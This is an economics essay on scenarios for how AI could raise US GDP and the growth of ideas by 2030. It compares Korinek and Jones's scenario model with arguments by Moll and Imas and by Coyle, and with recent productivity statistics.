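Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put a similar formula inside a model of the whole American economy and add a separate equation for ideas. Anthropic's institute published the paper. Anton Korinek heads the company's economic studies of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), and Charles Jones joined Anthropic in mid-2026. The company has an obvious interest in public expectations of how powerful AI will be, but the paper lists every input, and an online tool lets readers change them.

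There are three scenarios, with no probabilities attached:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work AI is used for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
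| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could reach 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude, and Acemoglu's 20 percent for a whole decade seems low by comparison. AI's share of all work would have to rise ninefold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario and 21-fold to reach the extreme one.

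GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also buy more machines. In the extreme scenario, TFP ends up 13.4 percent higher than it would without AI, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger.

### Why ideas contribute so little by 2030

In the model, research receives a share of GDP that rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. Let R be that budget. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas follow

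Ȧ ∝ R A^φ

with a difficulty parameter of 2.86. (This is the familiar 3.1, converted because Korinek and colleagues measure ideas by their effect on workers' productivity and research by the goods it uses up.)

AI enters this equation only through R. It makes the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on research. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about a third larger, so the research budget is too, and ideas grow by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67. That growth rate is about a fifth higher, but the difference is only 0.35 percentage points. The increase also comes late, because most of the extra GDP arrives after 2027.

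The equations imply that ideas account for roughly 0.6 percentage points of the 32.4 percent gain in GDP in the extreme scenario, and 0.2 points of the 8.3 percent gain in the substantial scenario. The rest, 96 to 98 percent of the extra output, depending on the scenario, comes from AI doing existing work and from the capital that goes with it.

Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound", and two assumptions in their model support that view. First, AI makes research cheaper only by making goods in general cheaper, so a laboratory that hands half of its work to AI agents gets no more of a boost than the average firm. Second, new ideas never make AI itself better. The model takes the productivity gain on each task as an input, which already includes any gains from AI improving itself.

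According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario. Better AI designs are ideas too, but here their effects count as automated work, so the split between ideas and automation is partly a matter of classification.

The table applies the same equation to a case where AI directly doubles research effort overnight, or raises it tenfold. It shows how much further ahead the technology in use would be than without the increase.

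| Research effort | Time from discovery to use | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | None | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Doubles | 5 years | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Tenfold | None | 45% | 68% | 83% |
| Tenfold | 5 years | 0% | 45% | 68% |

Doubling research effort would raise output by 7 percent in five years, more than ten times what ideas contribute in the extreme scenario. The finding that ideas add little to output by 2030 therefore depends on the assumption that AI helps research only by increasing its budget.

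The gains from more research would arrive slowly, both because they build up gradually and because new ideas take time to come into use. Even if ideas were used immediately, doubling research effort would take 15 years to produce slightly more than half of its eventual 27 percent gain. Any delay before use would add to that time. The delay is shortest for software, so most of the early gains would come from there.

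The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought AI could raise GDP growth most by helping with research and development. They were looking as far ahead as 2050, so their view is consistent with a small effect by 2030.

### What double-digit growth would need

Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and other AI insiders have gone higher. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "Probably not." They are not sceptical about the technology, and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They just don't expect it to show up in GDP at anything like the same speed. For the next 10 to 15 years they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. (Alex Imas also works for an AI company, as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to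 the podcast *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026).)

They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years expects growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth can't jump overnight, the later years have to make up for slower early ones. If growth started at 2 percent and rose steadily, it would have to reach about 7.5 percent by the fifteenth year to double incomes.

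Moll and Imas accept that growth theory permits explosive growth, which even a slightly modified Solow model will produce. They object that such growth requires five things that probably won't all happen.

Automation would have to be fast and spread across the whole economy. This looks like their best point for the next five years, because the extreme scenario requires a 21-fold rise. Korinek doesn't really disagree. He told Michigan Public that there is no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it."

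People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines make. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes an example of the opposite from Benjamin Jones. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Corn became so cheap that harvests like this add very little to GDP, and farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift in the same way towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services where customers want a person. How much this slows growth depends on how many such jobs, inputs and services remain, and AI may automate many industries at once, whereas farming was only one.

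Firms must then invest enough to produce the extra output and find buyers for it, and neither is guaranteed. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher, so nearly all of the extra spending must come from people who own capital. The model assumes that all output is sold, but it does vary investment. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, the gain in GDP drops from 32 to 21 percent.

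Their fourth condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. It seems the least important of the five for growth rates. A constant yearly loss makes a country poorer without slowing its growth. Even if losses rose from zero to 5 percent of GDP over ten years, they would reduce annual growth by only about half a percentage point.

The last condition, that AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively, isn't strictly necessary. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent while the general stock of ideas grows at 2 percent, although AI has to improve very quickly. Trammell and Korinek likewise found that automating production could be enough. So Moll and Imas overstate their case when they say all five conditions must hold, though the first three would be demanding on their own.

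They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker claim than their argument, since they would win it even if growth hit 12 percent. Even their 4 to 5 percent would be fast growth. Growth in the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent, in 1999, and they describe a rate close to that lasting a decade or more.

### What the extra output would be for

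In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that research on AI and growth should start with what people would want the extra output for. Few researchers ask this, and nearly all ask how much more the economy could produce. In her view, economic value comes from meeting human needs, so a discovery raises growth only as far as people care about the problem it solves.

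Coyle's clearest example is artificial light. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to afford an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Nobody would give up electric light, but people want only a limited amount of it, and electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP. Printing is 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI to follow the same pattern, with value shifting towards trust, human relationships and things made by hand.

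Cheap light made people much better off, even though lighting is a small share of GDP, and the hours they no longer worked to pay for it went into something else. But because that share is small, the next improvement in lighting will add very little to growth. This is Baumol's cost disease described in terms of customers' spending.

Coyle's argument is stronger when applied to ideas. In the equation for Ȧ, a 1 percent improvement is worth the same wherever it occurs. If machines mostly discover what is easy for them, such as theorems and faster code, the number of ideas could soar while the things people would pay most for, like a treatment for dementia, arrive no sooner. But demand could also speed up growth, because companies choose what their AI researchers work on and have a strong incentive to choose problems that customers will pay to solve.

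### What the productivity figures can show

*US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported a first estimate that American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter. In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020.

Quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and the longer averages are less impressive. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019 but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, and it fell in the latest quarter.

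These numbers can't show which scenario is right, because the three scenarios' predictions barely differ so far. With the model's inputs for mid-2026, AI should have raised TFP by only about 0.3 percent in total. The revision to the past year's growth in output per hour was about as large, from the 2.1 percent reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

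Output per hour is a poor measure of new ideas because it also rises when firms buy more equipment, and AI companies have been buying a great deal of it. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, by counting the spending on data centres, and understate its wider benefits. Firms often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense, not as an investment, so some of the research never appears as an asset.

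A burst of productivity growth could also be either temporary or lasting. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI to a light bulb and a microscope, among other things. Light bulbs raised productivity growth while people were installing them, and the effect faded once everyone had them. A microscope can go on raising it, because scientists use it to find new things. AI of either kind would raise productivity growth while it was spreading. We could tell which kind it was only after most firms had adopted it, by seeing whether growth fell back or held up.
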